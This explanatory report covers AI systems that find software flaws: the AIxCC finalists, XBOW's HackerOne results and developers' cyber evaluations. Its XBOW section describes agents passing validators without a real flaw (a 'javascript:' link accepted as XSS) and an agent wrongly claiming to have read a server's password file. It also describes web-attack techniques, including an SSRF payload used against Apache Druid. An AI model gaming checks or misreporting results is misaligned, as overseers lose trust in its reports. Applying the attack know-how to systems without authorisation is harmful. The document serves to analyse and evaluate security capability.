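The two pipelines also help each other. RoboDuck passes every input its agent tries to the fuzzers, including the failures. For example, an input that gets past FreeRDP's identifier check without overflowing anything doesn't prove the flaw, but a fuzzer can start from it and randomly change the later parts of the message. Theori sometimes saw a fuzzer crash the program this way before the agent did. Five finalists passed material from models to fuzzers, and three also passed material from fuzzers to models. An agent can use a fuzzer's coverage record to find code that the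 fuzzer hasn't reached. Fuzzers also produce inputs that reach a suspicious line without triggering the flaw, which give an agent a better starting point than an empty file.

### Four ways to divide the work

The finalists differed mainly in how much of the search they left to models. Zhang and colleagues describe BugBuster as centred on traditional fuzzing and program analysis, with models limited to jobs such as writing seeds during the bug search. Its team, 42-b3yond-6ug, was based at Northwestern University and preferred simple, stable techniques. *AIxCC finals*, a comparison that the rival team Trail of Bits based on interviews before the results, describes BugBuster's scheduler as using reinforcement learning to coordinate several fuzzers. BugBuster spent $1,100 of its $39,800 total on models, or less than 3%.

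Theori's RoboDuck took nearly the opposite approach, using models for every part of the task and keeping fuzzing and static analysis as backups. Theori's staff included members of the team that had won the Cyber Grand Challenge with Mayhem, but they chose this design partly because it would improve "for free" as models improved. RoboDuck's future results should therefore follow those of bare models more closely than any other finalist's. Zhang and colleagues found agents for writing triggering inputs directly in five of the seven systems, although Theori thought that no other team had used models this way.

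One of the other four was FuzzingBrain, built at Texas A&M University. It contained 23 strategies, and models wrote over 90% of its code. Trail of Bits guessed that models also produced about 90% of its proofs, with fuzzing as a fallback, so it was among the most model-dependent systems in the contest.

Trail of Bits, a New York security company, took a middle course with Buttercup, dividing the work into fixed steps and using models only where its engineers thought conventional tools fell short. For example, models wrote programs that produced seeds, and fuzzers did much of the search. According to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup*, the system used only non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through a problem at length. The team believed mid-priced models would be enough if engineers had divided the problem well. Kim and colleagues report that Buttercup still sent its models 12.8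 billion tokens (fragments of text), about three times as many as Atlantis.

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, combined as many approaches as possible in its system, Atlantis, including any technique that found something the others missed. The team built three separate bug-finding systems that shared very little. The one for C rebuilt each program with extra code to guide its fuzzers and used models lightly. Another, called Multilang, worked on both C and Java, avoided that rebuilding and relied more on models. If an unusual program broke the C system, Multilang could carry on. In the organisers' incomplete logs, Multilang accounted for 84 of the 118 proofs that passed verification, or 71%. It isn't clear how much of this was due to models, since Multilang also ran fuzzers.

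The table lists the finalists by final score. The flaw counts come from Kim and colleagues and seem to be counts of accepted proofs, so they may include a few real flaws. The other figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

| System | Final score | Flaws found | Points from patches | Spent on models | Spent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 | 171.0 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
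| Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 | 100.9 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 | 101.6 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 68.8 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 28 | 54.3 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 41 | 14.2 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 4.9 | $600 | $7,100 |

BugBuster found 41 flaws, only two fewer than the winner, but came sixth because its patches earned very few points. Buttercup, FuzzingBrain and Artiphishell each found 28 flaws, although one spent seven times as much on models as another. Zhang and colleagues note that spending on models closely tracks the final score. This is not very surprising, because every team relied on models to write patches, and a patch was worth three times as much as proof of a flaw. Spending tracks the number of flaws found much less closely.

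The agent-led and fuzzing-first designs also cost about the same per flaw found, roughly $940 for RoboDuck and $970 for BugBuster, compared with $2,400 for Atlantis. These figures divide total spending, including patching, by the number of flaws found, so they overstate the cost of discovery alone.

### Reconciling the counts

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63. That correction alone raised the share found from 77% to 86%. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found. DARPA reported this figure as 68%, which is actually the share of all 63 planted flaws that they patched.

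DARPA compared the 86% with 37% at the semifinal. Not all of the increase came from progress in AI. The models had improved, but the teams had also had another year and $2 million each, and the challenges were different. lkmidas (2025), a member of the BugBuster team, believed that neither the team's system nor the contest's infrastructure had been mature enough at the semifinal. The organisers also fixed problems, including a semifinal rule that a system had to prove a flaw itself before it could earn points for a patch, which had held back systems that were better at patching flaws than at finding them.

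The published counts of real flaws differ. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java, with 11 patches. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues counted 25 distinct zero-days in 10 projects, 12 of them patched. They used the organisers' database but don't explain the difference. The organisers were still reporting flaws to maintainers in August, so the simplest explanation is that they confirmed more after the announcement. For a forecast, 25 is probably the better estimate of what the systems had found, though people knew of only 18 in August 2025.

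On either count, the seven finalists' systems together had found many unknown flaws by the summer of 2025, at about the same time as Big Sleep. But Team Atlanta credits Atlantis with six of the 18, one of which seems to come from the semifinal. Whether six flaws is "many" depends on how a forecaster words the question.

DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per competition task, which is not the cost per vulnerability. The seven teams spent about $355,500 in total, or roughly $1,060 per team for each scored challenge, so a task in DARPA's figure must be smaller than a challenge.

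### How crashes and bad disks shaped the ranking

Atlantis scored almost 80% more than Buttercup, but the gap doesn't measure how much better its methods were. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to stability, meaning whether a system kept running. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on, then largely stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the round's seven phases. The likely cause was a Wireshark challenge with 47 fuzz targets. Each took up about 20.9 gigabytes once compiled, so a system needed around a terabyte of disk space and could crash if it managed its disks badly. This remains a hypothesis because the teams had uploaded only part of their logs.

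Other failures have clearer explanations. Lacrosse's scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered, and the system's only output was more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. BugBuster lost most of its points for patches because of an error in its submission code. Atlantis silently failed on every challenge from Apache POI, a Java library for office documents.

To avoid patching fuzz targets, Atlantis skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, and this rule could have made it fail completely. Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta noticed that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in project names, which would have made Atlantis skip everything. The team corrected the code, and later found that none of the final's projects had such a name. The finalists had to release their systems as open source, but the systems still depended on the contest environment in ways like this. Chin,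 Kim and colleagues describe all seven as largely unusable outside their original teams.

Several systems also lost flaws they had already found. One planted flaw in systemd, a program that starts and manages services on Linux, causes a crash only when the input runs a second time. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran it once, got no crash and discarded a valid proof. In shadowsocks, a tool for encrypted connections, five planted overflows were in one function and differed only in their line numbers, so systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as a single flaw. A flaw in the video decoder dav1d required a sanitizer that detects arithmetic overflows, and only Buttercup handled it correctly, although several other teams had included that sanitizer.

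RoboDuck lost second place to Buttercup because of the accuracy rule. Theori let RoboDuck submit some patches for flaws it had not proved, and Team Atlanta credits it with three correct patches of this kind. But only 31.7% of RoboDuck's patches were correct, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. RoboDuck was ahead of Buttercup before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and finished 8.7 points behind.

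Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent could have finished in the top three if it had worked reliably throughout. The ranking is therefore almost useless for inferring the models' ability. A system could score badly because of a full disk, though a good score does show that its design worked.

### What fuzzing alone would have found

Because the scores were a poor guide, Zhang and colleagues tested the planted flaws separately. They ran a parallel fuzzer, without any language model, on each fuzz target that could reach a planted flaw. Each run had 16 cores and up to six hours. They repeated the experiment three times, using 8,906 CPU-hours in all, and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it.

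| Result | All planted flaws | C | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing alone found it | 34 of 63 (54%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| Fuzzing missed it, but a contest system found it | 22 (35%) | 8 (20%) | 14 (61%) |
| Neither found it | 7 (11%) | 2 (5%) | 5 (22%) |

Together, the contest systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing had missed, or 76%. Each system found fewer on its own, with six of the seven finding between 7 and 16, but the combined total is higher because different systems found different flaws. The first two rows of the table add up to 56, whereas DARPA counted 54 planted flaws found in the contest, so the laboratory fuzzer apparently triggered two flaws that all seven systems missed.

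Plain fuzzing could account for most of what the contest systems achieved in C, but very little of what they achieved in Java. Java programs often need inputs with a strict structure, such as XML, and the seed inputs that came with the Java projects were poorer than those for C. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

Of the 22 flaws that the systems added to what fuzzing had found, 15 (68%) were in challenges that pointed to a code change, although those challenges contained only 30 of the 63 planted flaws. The other 7 were among the 33 flaws in challenges that required searching a whole program. Big Sleep's first SQLite find also began with a code change. A forecast should probably treat searching near a known change and searching an entire program as separate tasks, because compound systems were much further ahead of fuzzing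 on the first.

Many of the additional flaws could be triggered only under conditions that random changes to an input seldom satisfy. Some inputs had to follow a particular file format, such as a PDF with a form embedded in it. Others had to remain harmful after a transformation, such as decompression or the decoding of a web address. A model can read the code for the transformation and write a script that reverses it. But two flaws in curl, a tool for transferring data, required several cryptographic steps in a row, and no system solved them. Zhang and colleagues think the models' small errors accumulated.

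They attribute most of the systems' advantage over fuzzing to language models, arguing that few teams had made major improvements to the fuzzers. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain consisted mostly of basic fuzzing and models, yet each found several flaws that the laboratory fuzzer had missed. Atlantis and BugBuster also had directed fuzzers, which steer testing towards chosen code, but these led to no unique finds in the code-change challenges.

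This argument is reasonable but indirect, since nobody removed the models from a finalist's system and ran it again. BugBuster complicates it, because it had no agent for writing triggering inputs but was still among the six systems that found at least seven of the flaws beyond plain fuzzing. Good fuzzers with model-written seeds must have been able to reach at least some of those flaws, and writing seeds is a much more modest use of a model than reading code and proving a flaw.

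The 54% figure for fuzzing could also be too high, because the fuzzer ran only on fuzz targets that the researchers knew to be vulnerable, while the contest systems had to divide their effort among 301 targets. It could be too low, because longer runs, other fuzzers or the teams' private seeds might have triggered more flaws. Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks contained 21 of the 63 flaws, and the organisers had made most of those flaws easy to fuzz in order to test patching and the handling of duplicates. Fuzzing would have done worse in a contest with harder C flaws. Many of the researchers also belonged to Team Atlanta, and some to two other finalists, so they were partly assessing their own work, although they used the organisers' data.

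For patching, Zhang and colleagues did test something close to a bare model. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, a proof and a sanitizer report for each planted flaw. It correctly patched 33 of the 63, for a total of about $120 in model fees. The contest systems together patched 43, but they had to find the flaws first. Of the Claude Code patches that passed every automatic test, human reviewers judged 38% to be wrong, often because the patch stopped the crash without fixing its cause.

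There was no equivalent test for finding flaws. Such a test would have given Claude Code, or a similar agent, the same source code and fuzz targets without a proof or a designed pipeline. Other evaluators tested models by themselves on a contest task, but nobody in this study ran them across all 63 flaws. The comparison therefore can't show how many of the 54 flaws the models would have found alone, or whether they would have found different ones.

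## How did XBOW reach the top of a bug-bounty leaderboard?

XBOW attacks websites from outside, whereas Big Sleep and the contest finalists searched source code, mostly for flaws that crash a program. It is a compound system built by a company of the same name. Oege de Moor, who used to run the research division of the code-hosting company GitHub, founded the company in January 2024. In June 2025 XBOW took first place in the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a payment called a bug bounty. HackerOne confirms that ranking, but most of the other figures come from XBOW itself.

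### Testing a website from outside

An outside tester usually cannot read a website's source code or rebuild the site with a sanitizer, so the evidence for a flaw has to come from the site's responses.

The flaws are also different. In many of them, a site treats a visitor's text as instructions. In reflected cross-site scripting (XSS), for example, a search page might repeat the visitor's search term without cleaning it first. An attacker can then write a link whose search term is a small program, which runs in the browser of anyone who clicks the link. In SQL injection, the visitor's text becomes part of a database command. In server-side request forgery, the attacker gets the server to fetch something from a machine that outsiders can't reach.

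These flaws are often easier to exploit than memory errors, because the attacker doesn't have to arrange bytes in memory. Much of the work is finding the right page and input among thousands.

### Short-lived agents with narrow jobs

XBOW has published less about its design than the contest finalists, who had to release their code. The company says its system first maps a site's pages, inputs and login steps. A coordinator then decides what to test and in what order, and directs thousands of agents that work in parallel.

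Ziegler (2025), XBOW's head of AI, explains in *Agents Built From Alloys* that each agent has to demonstrate one kind of flaw in one part of a site. At each step, the model chooses a terminal command, a Python script or one of XBOW's own testing tools. XBOW vets the action, runs it and returns the result. The agent normally stops after 80 steps. Longer runs sometimes succeed, but Ziegler found it more efficient to start a new agent without the false assumptions the old one had accumulated.

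HackerOne offered hundreds of thousands of possible targets, so XBOW also had to choose where to send its agents. According to the company's *The Road to Top 1*, models and staff together worked out which sites each programme allowed people to test. They made some mistakes, and one programme removed XBOW because its rules banned automatic scanners. Software then scored the sites on features such as login forms, firewalls and the number of reachable pages. It also compared text and screenshots to avoid testing near-identical sites.

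### Why a model should not judge its own findings

Agents can be wrong even when they run their own tests. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) describes an agent that claimed to have read a server's password file. Because of a quoting mistake in its command, it had read its own machine's password file instead.

Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works at XBOW, argues that a model's verdicts on suspected flaws are unreliable mainly because real flaws are rare. If one in 10,000 suspected flaws is real and a model judges each one correctly 99% of the time, then in a batch of 10,000 it will probably recognise the real flaw but also accept about 100 false ones. Only about 1% of the flaws it accepts will be real.

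The result depends heavily on how rare real flaws are assumed to be. If one in ten suspicions were real, the same model's findings would be about 92% correct. Narrowing the list first, as Theori did with RoboDuck, therefore helps. But Dolan-Gavitt reports that models asked to confirm flaws had very high false-positive rates in practice. He says this may change, since Google and OpenAI had recently reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that checked their own work.

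XBOW requires the agent to supply evidence that ordinary code can check. When the company controls the target, it can plant a canary, a long random string in a place that no outsider should be able to read. An agent that returns the string has almost certainly found a flaw, because guessing it is practically impossible. XBOW used a canary on an internal web server to confirm a request-forgery flaw in Apache Druid, an analytics database. Druid joined pieces of text to build the address to which it forwarded a request. In a web address, text before an @ sign can count as a user name rather than the server's name, so the agent added `@internal-web/flag.txt` and made Druid fetch the string from the internal server.

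XBOW can't plant anything on a website it doesn't own, so its checks there are less direct. For XSS, a validator opens the agent's link in an automated browser and looks for a particular message on the right site. For SQL injection, the agent supplies two requests, one that tells the database to pause for one second and another that tells it to pause for five. The validator sends both and measures the difference in response time.

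Models sometimes passed such checks without finding a flaw. In one case, the XSS validator accepted a `javascript:` address, which runs a script in the browser without involving the website. A stricter check, such as requiring a script that can fetch any named file instead of a single request that returns a password file, lets through fewer false claims but also rejects more real ones.

The "zero false positives" in Dolan-Gavitt's title is best read as an aim. De Moor told CyberScoop (*Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*) that the false-positive rate varied from 0 to 10% by type of flaw. XBOW acknowledges that some of its validators use a language model.

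### Two models in one conversation

XBOW has run on several models. The company first used OpenAI's GPT-4, then switched to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. In 2025 it began to combine models in what Ziegler calls an alloy. At each step of a run, XBOW randomly chooses which of two models to call. Both models see the same conversation, and each sees all the earlier replies as its own. If a task needs five good ideas, one model can contribute three and the other two, without any extra model calls.

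Ziegler reports that success rates on fixed benchmarks rose from 25% to 40%, and soon after to 55%. Some of that rise may have come from better models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 arrived in the same period. His comparison of pairs of runs is cleaner:

| Two runs per task | Tasks that at least one run solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in both | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in both | 57.5% |
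| One run with each model | 57.2% |
| An alloy of the two models in both | 68.8% |

Running each model once was no better than running the stronger one twice. The alloy solved 11 percentage points more, so the gain came from mixing the models within a run. Mixing helped most when the models did poorly on different tasks. When Ziegler made an alloy of two Anthropic models, its solve rate was only the average of theirs.

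The company ran these tests itself, but they show a real difficulty for forecasts. Evaluating each model separately would miss the gain, even if forecasters took the better of the two scores. But an alloy needs no security tools. Evaluators could use an alloy in a general agent loop, so the gain isn't evidence for a security-specific pipeline.

### From staged tasks to unknown flaws

XBOW's first public result was on staged tasks. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) describes 104 capture-the-flag tasks that the company commissioned from penetration-testing firms, whose staff break into systems with the owner's permission. The tasks were new, so no model could have seen the solutions in training. Five professional testers had 40 hours to solve as many as they could.

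XBOW solved 85% of the tasks, the same share as the best tester, Federico Muttis, who had over 20 years' experience. The second-best solved 59%, and the five testers together solved 87.5%. XBOW beat everyone on the easy and medium tasks, but Muttis beat it on the hard ones.

XBOW took 28 minutes, but comparing that with the testers' 40 hours is a little unfair. Forty hours was the time limit, which gave the testers about 23 minutes per task, while software can attempt many tasks at once. Every task also contained a flaw. The result is still impressive for August 2024. De Moor later estimated, in comments to CyberScoop, that leading models had been solving about 16% of such challenges shortly before then. He didn't say which challenges he meant, so comparing that figure with XBOW's score doesn't show how much XBOW's design added.

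By July 2025 Ziegler considered the original tasks mostly too easy for XBOW's agents. Others have since come close to the 2024 score with simpler designs. pwnkit's *Competitive Landscape*, a page by the maker of a competing tool, lists a single agent that solved about 78% of the tasks for $122 in total.

The company next searched for unknown flaws in open-source web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. XBOW had the source code and attacked each package 100 times for each kind of flaw. Dolan-Gavitt counted 174 reported vulnerabilities, 46% of them reflected XSS, and a backlog of about 650 more issues. He found that tracking down maintainers and sending them reports was the hardest step to automate.

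### What happened to 1,060 reports

On HackerOne, XBOW had to attack live systems without their source code, and the owners of those systems could reject its reports. HackerOne co-founder Prins confirms in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that XBOW ranked first in the US. He also told Bloomberg that no company's AI product had led the US ranking before, according to The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot*.

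The later claim that XBOW ranked first worldwide rests on the company's word. Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* on 18 August that XBOW had just reached the top of the global ranking for the second quarter. HackerOne had started listing companies and individuals separately on 5 August, and Waisman doesn't say whether the global ranking still included both.

By late June XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The outcomes below are the company's figures, and the points come from *Reputation*, HackerOne's current scoring guide.

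| Outcome | Reports | Meaning | Reputation points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The owner fixed the flaw | +7 |
| Triaged | 303 | The owner accepted the report but had not fixed the flaw | +7, lost if the report isn't finally resolved |
| New or pending | 158 | No decision yet | None yet |
| Duplicate | 208 | Somebody had already reported the flaw | From −5 to +2 |
| Informative | 209 | The owner saw no need to act | 0 |
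| Not applicable | 36 | The owner or XBOW's staff withdrew or rejected the report | −5, or 0 if the sender withdrew it |

The categories add up to 1,044, which is close to "nearly 1,060". Programme owners had accepted 433 reports, or 41% of all submissions and 49% of those with a decision. This contradicts the same post's claim that owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable problem.

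But some of the other half also described real flaws. A duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone else reported first, and XBOW says many of the "informative" reports covered types of flaw that a programme's policy excluded. If the duplicates are real, owners accepted or already knew about the flaws in about 72% of the reports they had ruled on.

HackerOne's own totals are consistent with these numbers. HackerOne (2025) counted more than 560 valid reports from autonomous agents, and its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), which covers the year to the end of June 2025, put the valid share at 49%. Witts (2025), in *HackerOne*, wrote that six such agents had submitted reports. XBOW's 433 would fit within the 560, but HackerOne published no separate figure for XBOW.

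The company's severity figures are less useful. XBOW reports that owners classed 54 of its submissions from the previous 90 days as critical, 242 as high, 524 as medium and 65 as low. The total, 885, is just over twice the number of reports that owners had accepted since XBOW started, so more than half of these ratings must belong to reports that owners had rejected, marked as duplicates or not yet decided on.

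### What first place measured

HackerOne's reputation score rewards submitting many acceptable reports. Under the current rules, 100 accepted reports without a bounty earn 700 points, while ten that each receive a top bounty earn 570. Informative reports don't lower the score, so a system that can send hundreds of reports risks little if many of them are informative.

The choice of programme also affects the score, because the bonus for a bounty, from 10 to 50 points, depends on how the payment compares with that programme's average. A bounty far above the programme's average earns the same bonus from a company that pays little as from one that pays a lot and attracts the best hackers.

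XBOW's record varied widely between programmes. In a Hacker News discussion titled *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, one commenter counted 22 valid reports of 24 closed for Walt Disney, but only 3 of 43 for AT&T. Another said that Disney pays no bounties, which suggests weaker competition. A third said that AT&T excludes far more kinds of flaw. These are forum comments, and either explanation could be right.

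Unpaid programmes may have contributed less to the ranking than critics assumed. XBOW says they account for most of its 303 triaged reports, but Prins writes that HackerOne's leaderboards already distinguished between paid and unpaid programmes, and reports to some unpaid programmes earn no reputation under the current rules.

XBOW did less well on other measures than in the ranking. Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW had a score of around 17, which reflected mostly low- and medium-severity flaws. The score fits the scale for Impact, which HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* defines as average reputation per bounty, although CyberScoop calls it a reputation score. On that scale, 17 would mean XBOW's typical bounty was around or slightly below a programme's average. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found less than $40,000 in bounties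 on XBOW's profile. HackerOne's top earner made about $1.08 million in a year. De Moor said XBOW's bounties didn't cover the cost of running it.

XBOW's staff also helped choose the targets and could supply login details, and engineers stepped in when a task took more than 100 attempts. HackerOne requires a person to check AI-generated reports, so XBOW's security team reviewed every finding before sending it. The 49% acceptance rate therefore reflects the reviewers' work as well as the system's. The company says the findings themselves were fully automated, which seems plausible given how the agents work, but it hasn't published how many its reviewers rejected.

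### Which milestone XBOW reached

Even with these reservations, the 130 resolved reports are enough to show that XBOW had found many unknown flaws in live systems by June 2025. De Moor named Amazon, Disney, PayPal and Sony among the companies that had received valid reports. One company, Palo Alto Networks, has publicly confirmed a find, thanking XBOW in *CVE-2025-0133* for reporting a reflected XSS flaw in GlobalProtect, the company's remote-access software. XBOW had presented this flaw as one of its notable finds, affecting over 2,000 machines, but Palo Alto Networks rated its severity as low.

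XBOW's proofs were also working exploits in a limited sense, since its XSS validator confirms a flaw only when the script runs. For many web flaws, a proof is nearly the same as a simple exploit. That doesn't make XBOW as capable as a system that can turn a memory error into control of a modern computer.

XBOW's record is weak evidence about harder flaws because its validators limit what it can find reliably. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws such systems find vary in impact but are all fairly easy to test for and confirm with a program. Errors in a website's rules are harder to confirm because the system has to know what the rules are. In the Bloomberg story that The Star carried, de Moor gave the example of a medical site where doctors may see many patients' prescriptions but patients may see only their own. Unless XBOW was told this,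 it had no reason to treat a patient seeing someone else's prescriptions as a flaw. People can plant canaries for such cases, and XBOW bypassed the access rules of Redmine, a project-management program, after they did, but this takes manual work on each target.

A bug-bounty report only has to show that a flaw exists. To carry out a full intrusion, an attacker would also have to use that first flaw to reach other machines, gain more access and avoid detection.

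More recent work involving XBOW includes very hard flaws. XBOW reports that in October 2026 one of its researchers, working with agents, combined three unknown Chrome flaws to break out of the browser's protections in six days, and that Google paid $250,000 for the result. Because an expert was involved, forecasters should not count this as an autonomous find or as evidence that XBOW's 2025 milestone extended to the hardest flaws. After testing Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the company also reported that newer models are powerful at finding flaws in source code (XBOW, 2026).

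## What did evaluations say about the same models at the time?

While Big Sleep, the contest systems and XBOW were finding flaws, the companies behind their models were testing those models for hacking ability. AI developers often publish the results of such tests in a system card or technical report when they release a model. They run the tests mainly to check whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI concluded that o3 and GPT-5 were below its cybersecurity threshold, and Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below its own. A model can help find unknown flaws and still be well below a threshold, so these conclusions are consistent with what the systems achieved.

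### What "below High" means

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, which it could do by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A "tool-augmented model" reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

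The phrase "tool-augmented model" could mean a model with a command line, or one inside a platform like XBOW. The definition of High doesn't include the phrase, although the framework says elsewhere that thresholds describe what "an AI system" might do. When OpenAI summarized the Critical threshold in a 2026 announcement, it mentioned only "a model", but the wording of a summary is weak evidence of a change in policy.

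This ambiguity matters for XBOW, which in the summer of 2025 was already automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws in real companies' websites. Whether the model inside it qualified as High depends on whether XBOW's tools count and whether cross-site scripting on a company's website is "operationally relevant". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and noted that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automated their work.

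OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) later described High in terms that sound stricter, as the ability to develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. Big Sleep's SQLite crash was not a working exploit, and the AI Cyber Challenge did not require a proof of vulnerability to be one.

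OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could lead to severe harm that people couldn't cause at the same scale or cost with tools from around 2021. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OSS-Fuzz was finding memory errors in open-source software years before 2021. A model that finds more of them is useful to defenders and attackers, but it doesn't clearly meet a standard set for harm on that scale.

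Applying the threshold also takes judgement. OpenAI first treated a launch as High in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

### The tests behind each system

The table below pairs each system with tests of a model that it used or could have used. *Gemma 2* (2024), a Google report on a family of smaller models, gives the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro as a comparison. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) similarly compares two downloadable models with o3. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) is Google's report on that model. De Moor and Ziegler (2025) quote the GPT-5 results from OpenAI's system card in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. The Claude result is from an outside test by Ristea and Mavroudis (2024), in *HonestCyberEval*.

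| System and date | Model | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Capture-the-flag tasks; spotting vulnerable code and security fixes | 51% to 67% on the spotting tests |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, June 2025 | o3, as an example of OpenAI's models | Capture-the-flag tasks up to professional level; complete attacks on a simulated network | Below High |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as an example of Anthropic's models | Triggering 14 planted flaws in Nginx, with the vulnerable files supplied and up to 15 attempts at each | 10 of 14 |
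| XBOW before GPT-5, mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably one of a pair | Google's tests of how much a model helps attackers | Below Google's threshold, but significantly better than earlier Gemini models |
| XBOW, August 2025 | GPT-5 | The same kinds of test as for o3 | Comparable to o3; below High |

Google's tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly didn't measure the kind of work Big Sleep did. Scores of 51% to 67% would be poor on a yes-or-no test where half of the code samples are vulnerable, because guessing scores 50%. But such a test requires a verdict on isolated code, whereas the model in Big Sleep started from a recent change, ran code to test its ideas, and learned from an error message. Capture-the-flag tasks are closer to that work. *Gemini* (2023) reports that when Google gave the previous generation of models a Bash command line for such tasks, they solved entry-level ones but struggled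 with those that needed longer exploration and planning. Big Sleep's successful run depended on that kind of sustained work.

Weak elicitation probably also contributed, since Naptime had already raised the same model's scores on Meta's buffer-overflow tests from almost zero to almost perfect. But even with a better prompt, the code-spotting tests would not have measured the model's ability to explore SQLite.

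Model evaluations match the AI Cyber Challenge systems less closely because the finalists used several models. Zhang and colleagues break down model spending by company, not by model version. Anthropic received about 70%, OpenAI about 25%, and Google nearly all of the rest. RoboDuck was unusual in spending over two-thirds of its model budget with OpenAI. Buttercup spent almost all of its model budget with Anthropic and avoided reasoning models, so an evaluation of o3 is little help in understanding Buttercup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was available to the teams, but they may not all have used it.

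With that caution, o3's result doesn't conflict with the final. OpenAI's network test requires a model to carry out an entire attack, while systems in the final only had to crash a program, often near a known code change. A model could be valuable for crashing programs and still fail to break into a network, which requires getting many steps right in a row. For example, a model that completes each step 80% of the time would finish a ten-step attack only about 11% of the time.

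Google's evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro was the closest to a warning. The model didn't reach Google's critical level for helping attackers, but it had improved enough that Google began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. XBOW doesn't specify which Gemini model was in its earlier pair, but it was probably 2.5 Pro, which Ziegler had used in his tests of model alloys. If so, Google had noticed the improvement that XBOW was benefiting from, while correctly reporting that the model was below the critical level.

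### GPT-5 in two sets of tests

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 showed little sign of progress in hacking. On capture-the-flag tasks, the version that reasons before answering scored slightly lower than o3. On the simulated networks, it solved no scenarios unaided, not even the easy ones. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 had scored 27% on capture-the-flag tasks in August 2025.

Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, had a somewhat better impression of GPT-5, which it tested at OpenAI's request on evading defences, exploiting networks and discovering vulnerabilities. It found meaningful improvements in planning and carrying out multi-step attacks. But GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach and didn't try it, either because it rated the approach unlikely to work or because it pursued a simpler idea that failed. Irregular judged GPT-5 smarter than earlier models but not a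 dependable hacking tool.

XBOW replaced the combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini in its platform with GPT-5. At the Black Hat security conference, the company had just shown the platform attacking live HackerOne targets, and a week later it repeated the run with only the model changed. It also compared the two versions on internal benchmarks and other live targets.

| What XBOW measured | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
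|---|---|---|
| Internal benchmark tasks solved | 55% | 79% |
| Median steps needed for an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False reports among file-reading flaws | 18% | 0% |
| Share of the other version's finds that it also found in one run | 23% | 70% |
| Live targets hacked in the repeated run | Baseline | Nearly twice as many |

If the two percentages in the fourth row describe the same overlap, GPT-5's agents found about three times as many vulnerabilities as the old models' agents. For example, 70 shared vulnerabilities would be 70% of 100 found with the old models and 23% of roughly 300 found with GPT-5. De Moor and Ziegler don't give the counts, and XBOW usually tests a site several times, which would let the weaker models catch up somewhat.

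The live results are less certain than the benchmark results. The second live run was a week later, and the websites may have changed in between. XBOW's validator also wrongly accepted some of GPT-5's cross-site scripting claims, so a few of its successes may have been false. XBOW sells the platform and had an interest in a dramatic result. Still, GPT-5 did better on all five measures, and none of these problems would easily explain a 24-point gain on fixed tasks.

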